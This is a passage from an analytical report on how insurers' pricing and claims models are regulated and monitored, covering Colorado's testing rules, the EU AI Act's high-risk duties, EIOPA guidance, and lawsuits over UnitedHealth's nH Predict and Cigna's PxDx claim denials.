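Regulation 10-1-1 required life insurers to describe their testing in annual reports, and insurers asked the Colorado Division of Insurance what to write. The Division answered in October 2024 that they could omit the description. A year later, it extended the waiver in its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), which covered only the reports for 2024 and 2025 and said that later reports should describe the testing. On June 10, 2026, the Division reissued the bulletin without an end date. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado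 Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the new version lets life, car and health insurers omit the description until the Division adopts a testing rule for their line of business.

The 2025 amendment also changed what insurers must correct. The original regulation required a framework designed to remediate unfair discrimination "if detected". The amended version adds that the detection must come "through quantitative testing requirements established by the Division", and no such requirements exist. If a life insurer ran its own test and found the six-point gap in the example, the 2023 wording would have required it to have a way to deal with the problem, but the present wording seems to require nothing. The insurer would still be unwise to ignore the gap, because the statute's general ban on unfair discrimination applies, but the regulation should not be weaker on this point than the statute.

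In spring 2025 the Division drafted a request for insurers' car insurance records, as a step towards a possible testing rule. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Academy Comments to CO DOI on PPA Data Call* (2025) offered technical advice, mainly that unfair discrimination "cannot be determined by analyzing premium independent from losses".

Suppose White drivers average $1,200 in premiums and $840 in claims, while Black drivers average $1,500 in premiums and $900 in claims. A test of premiums alone finds a 25% gap. Claims differ by only about 7%, so if premiums were proportional to claims, Black drivers would pay about $1,286. The difference in claims does not explain the other $214. Here the comparison supports an allegation of discrimination, but with different claims figures it could count against one. Expenses and timing would complicate the comparison. The Academy gives the example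 of a six-month policy that starts on July 1 in a dataset that ends on July 31. If an analyst counts the whole premium but only one month of claims, the customer looks badly overcharged.

Car insurance suits this approach better than life insurance because car claims come sooner and in larger numbers. The Division could reasonably start there, although results for small groups would still require several years of data.

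### What the filed reports show

The public can learn almost nothing from the reports. Under the statute, documents that insurers give the Division are confidential, exempt from open-records requests and subpoenas, and inadmissible in private lawsuits. The commissioner may publish aggregated or anonymous data, but does not seem to have published any such summary of the reports. Even a full set of reports would contain few findings on racial disparities, because insurers may leave out the description of their testing.

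The 2021 law required the Division to tell legislators each year about any rate changes that resulted from the bans. That duty expired on July 1, 2025, a year before the first full reports from car insurers were due. Without revealing trade secrets, the commissioner could still publish how many companies attested to compliance, how many filed corrective action plans and how many ran their own test.

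### New York's alternative

New York's Department of Financial Services set out a less prescriptive test in Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 (July 2024), which interprets existing law on underwriting and pricing. An insurer should first check whether its external data or AI has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If so, it should ask whether there is a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation, and then look for a less discriminatory variable or method that would still meet its business needs. The letter suggests several statistics, including the ratio of approval rates (84/90, or 0.93, in the Colorado example), but lets the insurer choose the statistic and the limit. That makes results hard to compare between companies. The search for an alternative is still an advantage over Colorado's draft, because an insurer might find that dropping one external variable halves the gap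 and barely affects its predictions.

### The Colorado AI Act and insurers

Colorado also passed a general AI law in 2024, the Colorado AI Act, which would have required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination by high-risk systems and to assess the systems' impact every year. The legislature repealed it before its effective date of June 30, 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on May 14. The new law will take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

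Both the 2024 Act and the new Act leave the regulation of insurers mostly to the insurance commissioner. An insurer subject to the 2021 law automatically complies with the new Act "in the practice of insurance", though the Act still covers its hiring decisions. Holland & Knight (2026) lists this among carve-outs that were "absent or less developed" in the 2024 Act. This carve-out was less developed, since the 2024 Act already treated insurers under the 2021 law as compliant.

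Suppose a landlord's software rejects Dana's application for a flat in March 2027. Within 30 days, the landlord must explain the software's role in the decision and how she can exercise her rights. She can ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision. If a car insurer's model rejects her the same week, she has only the protections that insurance law provides, including the complaint process under Regulation 10-1-1. But the new Act lets the commissioner write further rules on notices to insurance customers, which could close much of this gap.

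Home insurance customers seem to get the least protection. Their insurers are exempt from the new Act because they are subject to the 2021 statute, but Regulation 10-1-1 doesn't cover home policies. An insurer could refuse renewals based on an aerial roof score without having to keep the inventory the regulation requires or give the explanation the Act requires.

The exemption covers insurers and their affiliates but does not mention independent vendors, so a vendor that sells a system for making insurance decisions would apparently have to tell its customers about material updates within a reasonable time. Such notice would have helped the insurer with the faulty accident data.

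Colorado's commissioner, Michael Conway, told Ross (*NAIC summer 2026*, 2026) that insurers first resisted the 2021 law but were later "exceptionally happy" to have it, because it kept them under a regulator they knew. Conway sees their change of mind as a reason for the NAIC to write a model law before other authorities step in. It is also a reason for Colorado to finish the testing rule, because the state exempted insurers from its general AI law on the ground that the commissioner already regulates their use of AI, and the 2021 statute made testing for discrimination a central part of that regulation.

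## The EU AI Act: monitoring duties for life and health insurance models

Colorado's rules for insurers' models are in force but incomplete. The European Union's AI Act of June 2024 contains more detailed duties, but the ones that matter most to insurers will not apply until December 2, 2027. No insurer has had to comply with them yet, so there is no record of how well they work. This section uses the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with this year's changes marked.

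### Which models are high-risk

The Act's monitoring duties apply only to "high-risk" AI systems, which it lists by purpose. The one entry specific to insurance covers systems that assess individual people's risk or set their premiums in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain which systems this entry does and does not cover, as follows.

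| High-risk | Not high-risk |
| --- | --- |
| Life insurance, including policies that repay a loan if the borrower dies | Car and home insurance |
| Health, accident and sickness insurance | Insurance-based investment products |
| Private long-term care insurance | Claims handling, even in health insurance |
| Personal pensions | Product design that doesn't assess individual people |

The most important exclusion is claims handling. Software that decides whether a health insurer pays for an operation is not high-risk, although software that prices the policy is. The Commission reasons that a claims system checks whether a claim is valid and how much is due, which is different from assessing risk. This fits the entry's wording but fits its purpose less well, because the Act's preamble justifies the entry by the serious consequences such systems can have for life and health, and a wrongly refused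 operation can do far more harm than a surcharge. The Act also treats similar decisions by public authorities differently, since another entry covers the systems they use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services.

A pricing system is still high-risk if it has a fraud detection feature, but separate fraud detection systems are excluded. A listed system can also be exempt if it poses no significant risk and does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting application documents. The exemption never applies to profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal traits such as health. Profiling is nearly all that underwriting models do, so few of them should be exempt.

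### Provider, deployer or both

A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. An insurer that builds its own pricing model is both, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. An insurer that buys a model is normally only the deployer, and the vendor, as provider, has the heavier duties.

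Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Suppose a vendor's underwriting system comes with a documented procedure for refitting it each year to the insurer's claims. An insurer that follows the procedure remains a deployer. If the insurer also adds data from customers' fitness trackers, which the vendor never assessed, it has probably become a provider.

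Repurposing is easier to do by accident. Suppose a health insurer buys a score that predicts which members would benefit from a free check-up. A year later, its pricing team finds that the score also predicts medical costs and adds it to the premium formula. The insurer is now the provider of a high-risk system. The vendor must give it technical documentation and information about known failures, unless the vendor had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. If it had, the insurer takes on every provider duty without the documents it needs to fulfil them, so its pricing team should check the contract before reusing the score.

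### The duties, from design to incident report

A provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life and feed monitoring data back into it. It must also test the system during development and before launch against metrics and thresholds that it has set in advance. The NAIC bulletin has no such requirement. But the Act doesn't require the provider to set limits in advance for monitoring after launch.

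Providers must also examine their data for bias. If nothing else would work, the Act lets them use sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose, provided they restrict access and delete the data afterwards. An insurer that knows its customers' ethnicity could therefore compare it with their premiums, instead of estimating race from names and addresses as Colorado's draft test does. Since July 2026, deployers and providers of other systems have also been allowed to use sensitive data this way, but they are not required to.

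The system must log events automatically, and both provider and deployer must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years after launch. Six months is short for a health policy that renews once a year, because the log may be gone by the time a customer questions the premium at renewal. The Act also requires logs to be kept for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which an insurer should probably read as several years.

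People must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The deployer must assign this oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and tell customers that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. The Act also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. If underwriters accepted 97% of a model's suggestions, as the adjusters did in the earlier example, a supervisor would have reason to ask whether they were really overseeing it.

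Before first using a system for life or health insurance pricing, the deployer must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights (Article 27). The assessment describes who could be harmed, how staff will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer must send the results to the authority and update the assessment when circumstances change.

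Article 72 requires the provider to have a written post-market monitoring plan and, under it, to collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" for as long as the system is in use. The provider must use this data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and data. The Act doesn't specify how often the provider must collect or analyse the data.

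The deployer also monitors the system, following the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 26 requires it to tell the provider and the authority without undue delay and to stop using the system. This is the clearest rule so far on what must happen when a result is bad. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

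Article 73 requires providers to report a serious incident as soon as they establish that the system probably caused it. The table gives the final deadline, counted from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident.

| Serious incident | Latest report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |
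| Death | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, such as a breach that harms people in several countries | 2 days |

Reports go to the market surveillance authority, which for insurers is normally the national financial supervisor. The maximum fine for breaching most provider or deployer duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so an insurer with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. Failing to carry out the rights impact assessment is not on the list of breaches that carry this maximum, so each member state has to set its own penalty for it.

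### One pricing fault, step by step

Suppose a health insurer builds its own pricing model and puts it into service in January 2028. The model adds 30% to the premium of anyone whose prescriptions suggest a chronic hormonal illness. On March 1 the national drug register changes its codes, and the model starts to treat a common contraceptive as a drug for that illness. By the end of June, 20,000 people, half of them women, have bought policies, and the insurer has overcharged 1,200 of the women by €600 a year each.

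An overall accuracy test would not detect this. Even if all the claims had arrived, overstating the expected costs of 6% of customers by 30% would lower the actual-to-expected ratio only to 0.98, or to 0.97 among women. A check on the inputs is more likely to detect it. The share of customers whom the model classes as having the illness has risen from 1% to 7%, which gives a population stability index of 0.12. An analyst would investigate if the insurer's monitoring plan set a limit of 0.10 but not if it set a limit of 0.25, and a plan with the higher limit may still comply with the Act.

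With the lower limit, an analyst finds the cause on July 10. As provider, the insurer must correct or disable the model immediately. As deployer, it must stop using the model and inform the supervisor if the fault threatens fundamental rights. That seems clear here, because EU law forbids insurers from charging women more for being women. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) cites Commission guidance that insurers should remove proxies for such traits unless their use has an objective justification, which a coding error does not provide.

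The same reasoning probably makes the fault a serious incident, which the insurer must report by July 25 at the latest. If the insurer had also overcharged women in two other member states, the deadline could be July 12. The insurer might dispute when the reporting period began, since it had the alert at the end of June but the explanation only on July 10. Once the insurer reports, the supervisor has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission and the national bodies that protect fundamental rights.

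None of these articles requires the insurer to repay the women. The women would have to rely on discrimination or insurance law, just as the wrongly refused drivers would under the NAIC bulletin. If the new code had affected men and women equally, the insurer might have had no serious incident to report, because an ordinary overcharge is not on the list.

### Relying on existing insurance rules

EU insurers must already follow governance rules, mainly under the Solvency II Directive, and the Act lets them meet some of its duties by complying with those rules.

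| Duty | What the Act allows insurers |
| --- | --- |
| Quality management | Following financial governance rules is enough, except for risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting |
| Risk management | May be part of existing procedures |
| Post-market monitoring | May be part of existing systems if protection is equivalent |
| Documents and logs | Kept with existing financial records |
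| Deployer's monitoring | Following financial governance rules is enough |
| Incident reports | Limited to breaches of fundamental rights if an equivalent reporting law applies |
| Rights impact assessment | No exemption, but may reuse parts of a data protection assessment |

There is a good case for letting insurers meet some of the Act's duties through existing insurance rules. Insurers already have actuaries, internal auditors and a risk management system, and EU product rules require them to monitor and review their products continuously. The same supervisor normally enforces both sets of rules, so a second set of files would add work without adding another reviewer. For quality management, the Act also excludes from this arrangement the three duties that bear most directly on a failing model.

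Letting deployers meet their monitoring duty by following general governance rules is harder to defend. Those rules require effective internal controls but were not written to address drift or biased outputs. EIOPA's opinion explains how they apply to AI, but it excludes high-risk systems to avoid overlap with the Act. An insurer that buys a high-risk pricing model can therefore meet its monitoring duty without that guidance.

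The vendor still has to monitor the model, but it needs the insurer's claims data to check whether predictions were right. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, so the vendor would be wise to secure the data by contract. The shortcut's scope is also unclear. It covers "the monitoring obligation", which probably leaves intact the duties to suspend a dangerous system and report an incident. But an insurer that barely monitors will seldom find the problems that would require it to do either.

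The arrangement is sensible for models that insurers build, because as providers they keep the full monitoring duty, but it does little for models they buy. EIOPA could fix much of this weakness by extending the monitoring part of its opinion to high-risk systems that insurers use but did not develop.

### The 2026 delay and models already in use

The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, and the resulting regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Commission had wanted the new start date to depend on when supporting measures were ready, but legislators chose fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. For insurers, the duties now start on December 2, 2027.

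The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and late national arrangements for supervision. Both are real obstacles. Without a standard, an insurer has to work out what an "appropriate level of accuracy" is without knowing whether its supervisor will agree.

The monitoring-plan template is also late. The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding one by February 2, 2026. The amended Act instead calls for guidance, including a template, by September 2, 2027. That leaves three months before the duties begin, which is enough time to complete the template but probably not to build the data feeds it depends on. The amendment did not formally postpone the articles on post-market monitoring and incident reports, because they are in a different chapter from the rules it delayed. But those articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the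 rules that make a system high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

The exemption for models already in use may matter more than the delay. If an insurer puts a system into service before December 2, 2027, the high-risk duties apply only if the system's design later changes significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) interprets such a change as a substantial modification. That term is hard to apply to an old model, because it refers to changes the provider did not foresee in its original assessment under the Act, and an old model never had that assessment. For credit scoring, the Commission's draft would borrow the definition of a material change from banks' capital rules. It is less clear which changes to an insurance model would count.

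Exempting old systems spares companies from reconstructing years of missing documentation. But if the insurer in the contraceptive example had launched its model in November 2027, it would have had none of the duties described above. The exemption may also lead some insurers to keep a drifting model for longer than they otherwise would. An insurer could presumably recalibrate an old model without losing the exemption, but a full refit with new variables might end it.

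The Commission also missed its February 2, 2026 deadline for guidelines on what counts as high-risk, according to Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems*. It published a draft on May 19, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and had not adopted a final version by mid-July. The final text will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the firm expects national authorities to follow the Commission.

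### Whether a GLM is an AI system

The largest open question for insurers is whether the Act covers generalized linear models. In *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary for the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE), Hadjistyllis (2026) expects the European Commission's guidelines to settle whether life and health pricing models are in scope.

The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions. A generalised linear model (GLM) plausibly qualifies, because software estimates its multipliers from data. But the Commission's guidelines on this definition, which EIOPA's opinion quotes, exclude systems that improve or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression", on the grounds that these systems do not go beyond basic data processing. Logistic regression is a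 kind of GLM, so an insurer could argue that its pricing model is outside the Act.

That argument is unreliable because the passage concerns optimisation and doesn't mention pricing people. The draft on high-risk systems also gives the example of a life insurance system that combines an applicant's age, health and family history with mortality tables, which are among the most traditional actuarial tools.

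In April 2026, EIOPA asked the EU institutions to clarify the AI Act's definition of an AI system so that it excludes generalized linear models (GLMs), arguing that GLMs have been in use since the 1980s and are not autonomous, according to MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU's AI Act* (2026). The Actuarial Association of Europe agreed, describing GLMs and the similar generalized additive models (GAMs) as well-established and transparent (AAE, 2026). Legislators left the definition unchanged in July. On July 10, EIOPA published another letter to the Commission, *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026), this time about the high-risk classification.

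If GLMs are not AI systems, they fall outside both the Act and EIOPA's opinion, which uses the Act's definition of an AI system. If they are AI systems but not high-risk, the opinion still applies to them, including its expectations on drift.

Transparency is a weak reason for dropping the monitoring duties, as US regulators concluded when life insurers made a similar request in the twelve-state pilot. The contraceptive fault could have happened in a GLM with a readable 1.30 multiplier, because the multiplier was correct and the input was wrong. EIOPA has a stronger case against the Act's other requirements, since the burden of producing the full set of high-risk documents for a formula that supervisors have understood for decades may well outweigh the benefit. The Commission could meet both concerns by exempting GLMs from most of the paperwork while keeping post-market monitoring and incident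 reports, though that would probably need another change to the Act.

### EIOPA's opinion on other systems

For car and home insurance, claims handling and separate fraud models, the main EU text on AI is the opinion that EIOPA addressed to national supervisors in August 2025. It interprets existing insurance law, as the NAIC bulletin does, and creates no new requirements. It asks insurers to match their controls to the risk of each system, taking into account how many customers the system affects, how far it acts on its own, and whether the cover is compulsory, as car insurance is.

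Under the opinion, insurers should use metrics that reveal drift or declining data quality early enough to fix the problem. They should also monitor outcomes regularly, with fairness metrics where appropriate. Customers harmed by a system need a way to seek redress, and an ordinary complaints procedure is normally enough. Insurers remain responsible for models they buy. If a vendor won't reveal how its model works, the insurer can use contract terms, outside audits or its own tests.

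An annex lists suggested records for higher-risk uses, including the level of performance the insurer considers satisfactory and how often it reviews the model. The annex is only illustrative, so an insurer can leave both out.

It also describes several fairness metrics, and whether an insurer finds a problem can depend on which one it uses. Suppose a fraud model flags claims for investigation, and the insurer compares one neighbourhood with everywhere else.

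| Area | Claims | Flagged | Fraud among flagged | Fraud among the rest | Honest claims flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbourhood | 1,000 | 200 | 21% | 1% | 17% |
| Elsewhere | 10,000 | 500 | 21% | 1% | 4% |

The model passes the metric that the annex calls calibration, because a flagged claim is equally likely to be fraudulent in both places. It fails "equalized odds", which compares error rates, because an honest customer in the neighbourhood is about four times as likely to face an investigation. Both results are correct. Because fraud is more common in the neighbourhood (5% of claims against 2%), no realistic model could satisfy both metrics.

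EIOPA lets insurers choose the metric, which is reasonable for pricing, where some of these metrics conflict with charging people according to their risk. For fraud checks, the harm is that honest claims are delayed, so a supervisor should ask for the error rates whichever metric the insurer prefers. In August 2027, two years after publishing the opinion, EIOPA plans to review how supervisors have applied it.

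## Health insurers' automated claim denials

The EU Act's high-risk duties don't cover claims handling. The best-documented disputes over insurers' claims software come from American health insurance. UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary naviHealth estimates how long elderly patients will need nursing care, and families accuse the company of ending payment when the estimated time runs out. Cigna's doctors allegedly signed large batches of denials that software had prepared. Journalists publicized both practices in March 2023. Both cases are still in court, and no judge has decided whether either tool led to a wrongful denial.

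### What nH Predict estimates

More than half of the people in Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for Americans aged 65 and over, belong to Medicare Advantage plans. In these plans, a private insurer receives a fixed payment for each member and provides the benefits, so it earns more when a member uses cheaper care. After a hospital stay, some members need weeks in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. Such a stay cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 on average in 2022, compared with about $1,900 for 30 days of nursing and therapy visits at home, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024).

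naviHealth has managed this kind of care for UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, since July 2019, and it also works for other insurers. UnitedHealth Group bought it in May 2020. Its tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past patients. The fullest public account of how it works is the company's own, in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The tool estimates how many days the patient will stay, how much therapy they will need, how far they will recover, how much help they will need at home and how likely they are to return to hospital.

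About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work with patients and facilities. Coordinators can approve care but not deny it. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 doctors, called medical directors. UnitedHealth Group maintains that these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict, and that coordinators stopped using the tool for admission requests in May 2023.

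Even if all of that is true, the estimate can affect who loses coverage, because coordinators use it to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still qualifies. Suppose a doctor wrongly ends coverage in 3% of reviews. A patient's risk of wrongly losing coverage then rises from 3% with one review to about 11% with four. A low estimate could lead to earlier and more frequent reviews, and so to more wrongful denials, even if the doctor never sees the estimate.

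### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

In November 2023, the families of two patients sued the company on behalf of all members in the same position. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleged that the company knew its model had a "90% error rate" and kept using it because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The 90% figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, not the model's error rate.

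According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the plaintiffs also allege that the company held its staff to nH Predict's estimates and that employees who deviate from them are "disciplined and terminated". The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected length. The company replied that "coverage decisions are only made by medical directors – not by AI".

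One patient's record illustrates the plaintiffs' allegation. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained a naviHealth document that projected 16.6 days of care for someone who entered a nursing facility on June 3, 2019. The patient's lawyer said that naviHealth issued a denial on day 17. A 1% margin on that projection would have been about four hours. But this is a single case, and the stay began before naviHealth started working for UnitedHealthcare.

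In February 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them, but two contract claims survive (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). These rest on the company's written statement to members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide their insurance claims. The plaintiffs could therefore win by showing that software took the physicians' place, without proving that anyone's coverage ended too early. They also seek damages on the theory that members overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026). A verdict for them might provide little evidence of how often nH Predict is wrong.

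The company's internal documents could provide more evidence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of March 9 requires the company to hand over its AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, documents on whether the tool's designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment, and records of how managers evaluated and paid coordinators and medical directors. The company can withhold the source code and the underlying data. The judge did not decide whether the company uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions. Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to seek class certification, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

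### What the Senate investigators found

The subcommittee opened its inquiry in May 2023 and obtained more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Its majority staff published their report in October 2024. These are UnitedHealthcare's denial rates for prior authorization requests.

| Requests | 2019 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All services | 7.3% | 7.6% |
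| Post-acute care (all facilities for recovery after hospital) | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities only | 1.4% | 12.6% |

In the years between, the post-acute denial rate was 10.9% and then 16.3%. The overall rate barely changed, because post-acute requests are a small part of the total. Medicare's regulators collected only the overall rate, so they could not have seen the post-acute increase.

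In 2022, CVS's denial rate for post-acute care requests was about three times its overall denial rate, and Humana's was more than 16 times its overall rate. CVS's post-acute denial rate stayed fairly stable, but the number of post-acute requests it put through prior authorization rose by 57.5%, while its membership grew by about 40%.

The internal papers show that UnitedHealthcare knew some automation came with more denials. In early 2021, it tested a model that approved some requests automatically and sent others to staff. Minutes record "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate", and attribute the increase to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. A committee tentatively approved the model the next month. Clinicians who used the model denied more requests, but the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations notes that the minutes don't show the model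 making denials instead of clinicians.

These figures are weaker evidence against nH Predict than they first appear. UnitedHealthcare denied 12.9% of skilled nursing requests in June 2024, according to a letter from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026). If nH Predict had been causing these denials and coordinators really had stopped using it for admissions a year earlier, the denial rate should have fallen. The company also denied 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, where it says it doesn't use nH Predict. Its own policies and incentives seem a more likely cause of the admission denials.

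But the named plaintiffs mainly complain about stays that ended too soon, and prior authorization figures don't measure those. The senators asked the company how many notices ending coverage it had issued, how many patients appealed and how many won. They also asked how often patients who won soon received another notice.

### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") software holds a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers each one justified. A doctor's office submits a claim with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. If the pair isn't on the list, the software sets the claim aside, and a Cigna doctor signs off on the denial. Suppose the list accepts a vitamin D test for bone disease but not for tiredness. A patient whose doctor wrote "tiredness" gets the bill, even if her medical record mentions a bone condition that would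 have justified the test.

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full time for the two months.

Cigna answered that PxDx is a simple tool for matching codes, not AI, and that it doesn't prevent care because the patient has already had the treatment. Hilton, in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, quotes its statement that "only a small subset of services" go through the process. Cigna seems to be right that PxDx isn't AI in the usual sense, since it uses a fixed list of codes and isn't trained on data. But that doesn't answer the plaintiffs' complaint, summarized in the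 *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), that doctors used the algorithm to deny thousands of claims without meaningful medical review. A doctor can skip the review whatever kind of software prepared the list.

The lawsuit, filed in July 2023, has narrowed. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed some claims because they were filed too late. He also accepted that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, after Cigna submitted a sworn statement from one of its doctors. Patients cannot easily dispute this, since only the insurer can see which process handled a claim. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) records that another plaintiff left in August 2026 and lists two who remain. Later that month the parties asked for more time, in a *Joint Stipulation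 and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

### What reversals reveal about the other denials

The "90% error rate" in the UnitedHealth complaint depends on treating appealed denials as typical of all denials. If an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 10 and the insurer reverses 9, the reversal rate is 90%. Even if all 10 appeals were decided correctly, the other 990 denials could all have been right or all wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 99.9%.

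Patients choose whether to appeal, and those with a strong case or a determined doctor are probably more likely to do so. The 10 are therefore not a random sample, and insurers with very different error rates can have the same reversal rate. If the 10 had been chosen at random, they would have been useful evidence despite the small number, because the error rate would then probably lie between about 55% and nearly 100%.

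| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong denials | 900 | 50 |
| Appeals against wrong denials | 9 (1%) | 9 (18%) |
| Right denials | 100 | 950 |
| Appeals against right denials | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Reversal rate | 90% | 90% |

The link between the two rates is simple if appeals always reach the correct answer:

odds that a denial was wrong = odds of reversal on appeal / k

Here k is how many times as likely a wrongly denied patient is to appeal as a rightly denied one. The odds that an appealed denial is reversed are 9 to 1. If k is 1, 90% of all denials were wrong. If k is 9, half were wrong, and if k is about 170, as at insurer B, 5% were wrong. An insurer can't learn k from its appeals, no matter how many it counts.

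Appeals don't always reach the correct answer, so a reversal doesn't prove that the denial was wrong. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. AHIP, the health insurers' trade association, made a similar point in Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) explains that insurers also have an incentive to reverse their denials. If an insurer upholds a denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and a loss there lowers the plan's official quality rating. Appeal figures also omit patients who were too ill to appeal.

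Reversals become more informative as more people appeal. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024 in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of skilled nursing denials, and insurers reversed 95% of the denials appealed. Insurers therefore ended up approving at least 17% of the requests they had first refused, and some of the unappealed denials may also have been wrong. The reversal rate was 97% for denials that naviHealth issued and 99.7% for UnitedHealthcare as an insurer. When insurers reverse almost every appealed denial, something is wrong with the first review, even if the only fault is in document collection.

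Denials from 2019 allow a rare comparison between the reversal rate on appeal and the error rate in a proper sample. The inspector general's staff checked a sample of that year's prior authorization denials against Medicare's rules and found that 13% should have been approved. Patients appealed 7.5% of denials that year, and insurers reversed more than 80% of those appealed, according to KFF. Using the reversal rate as the error rate would have overstated the share of incorrect denials about sixfold.

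If both figures are right and every reversal corrected a mistake, then nearly half of wrongly denied patients appealed, compared with fewer than 2% of other denied patients. That difference seems too large. Many reversals probably followed new documents or an insurer's wish to avoid the independent reviewer. Still, 13% of denials is a lot, about 85,000 requests for the whole year by the inspector general's estimate.

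A sample like this can be small. If 13% of denials are wrong, a random sample of 200 will usually give an estimate within five percentage points of the true rate.

### What a human reviewer adds

Both companies answer their critics by pointing to the doctors who make or sign the denials. How much protection this gives depends on whether doctors notice when a suggestion is wrong. Experiments on automation bias suggest that experts often miss such errors.

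In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists scans to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated about 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

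Computer advice that is sometimes wrong can still improve decisions overall. In *Automation bias: empirical results assessing influencing factors* (2014), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt asked 26 British family doctors to prescribe for 20 invented patients, then showed them computer advice that was wrong in six cases. The share of correct prescriptions rose from 50% to 58% after the doctors saw the advice, but in about 5% of cases they switched from a correct prescription to a wrong one.

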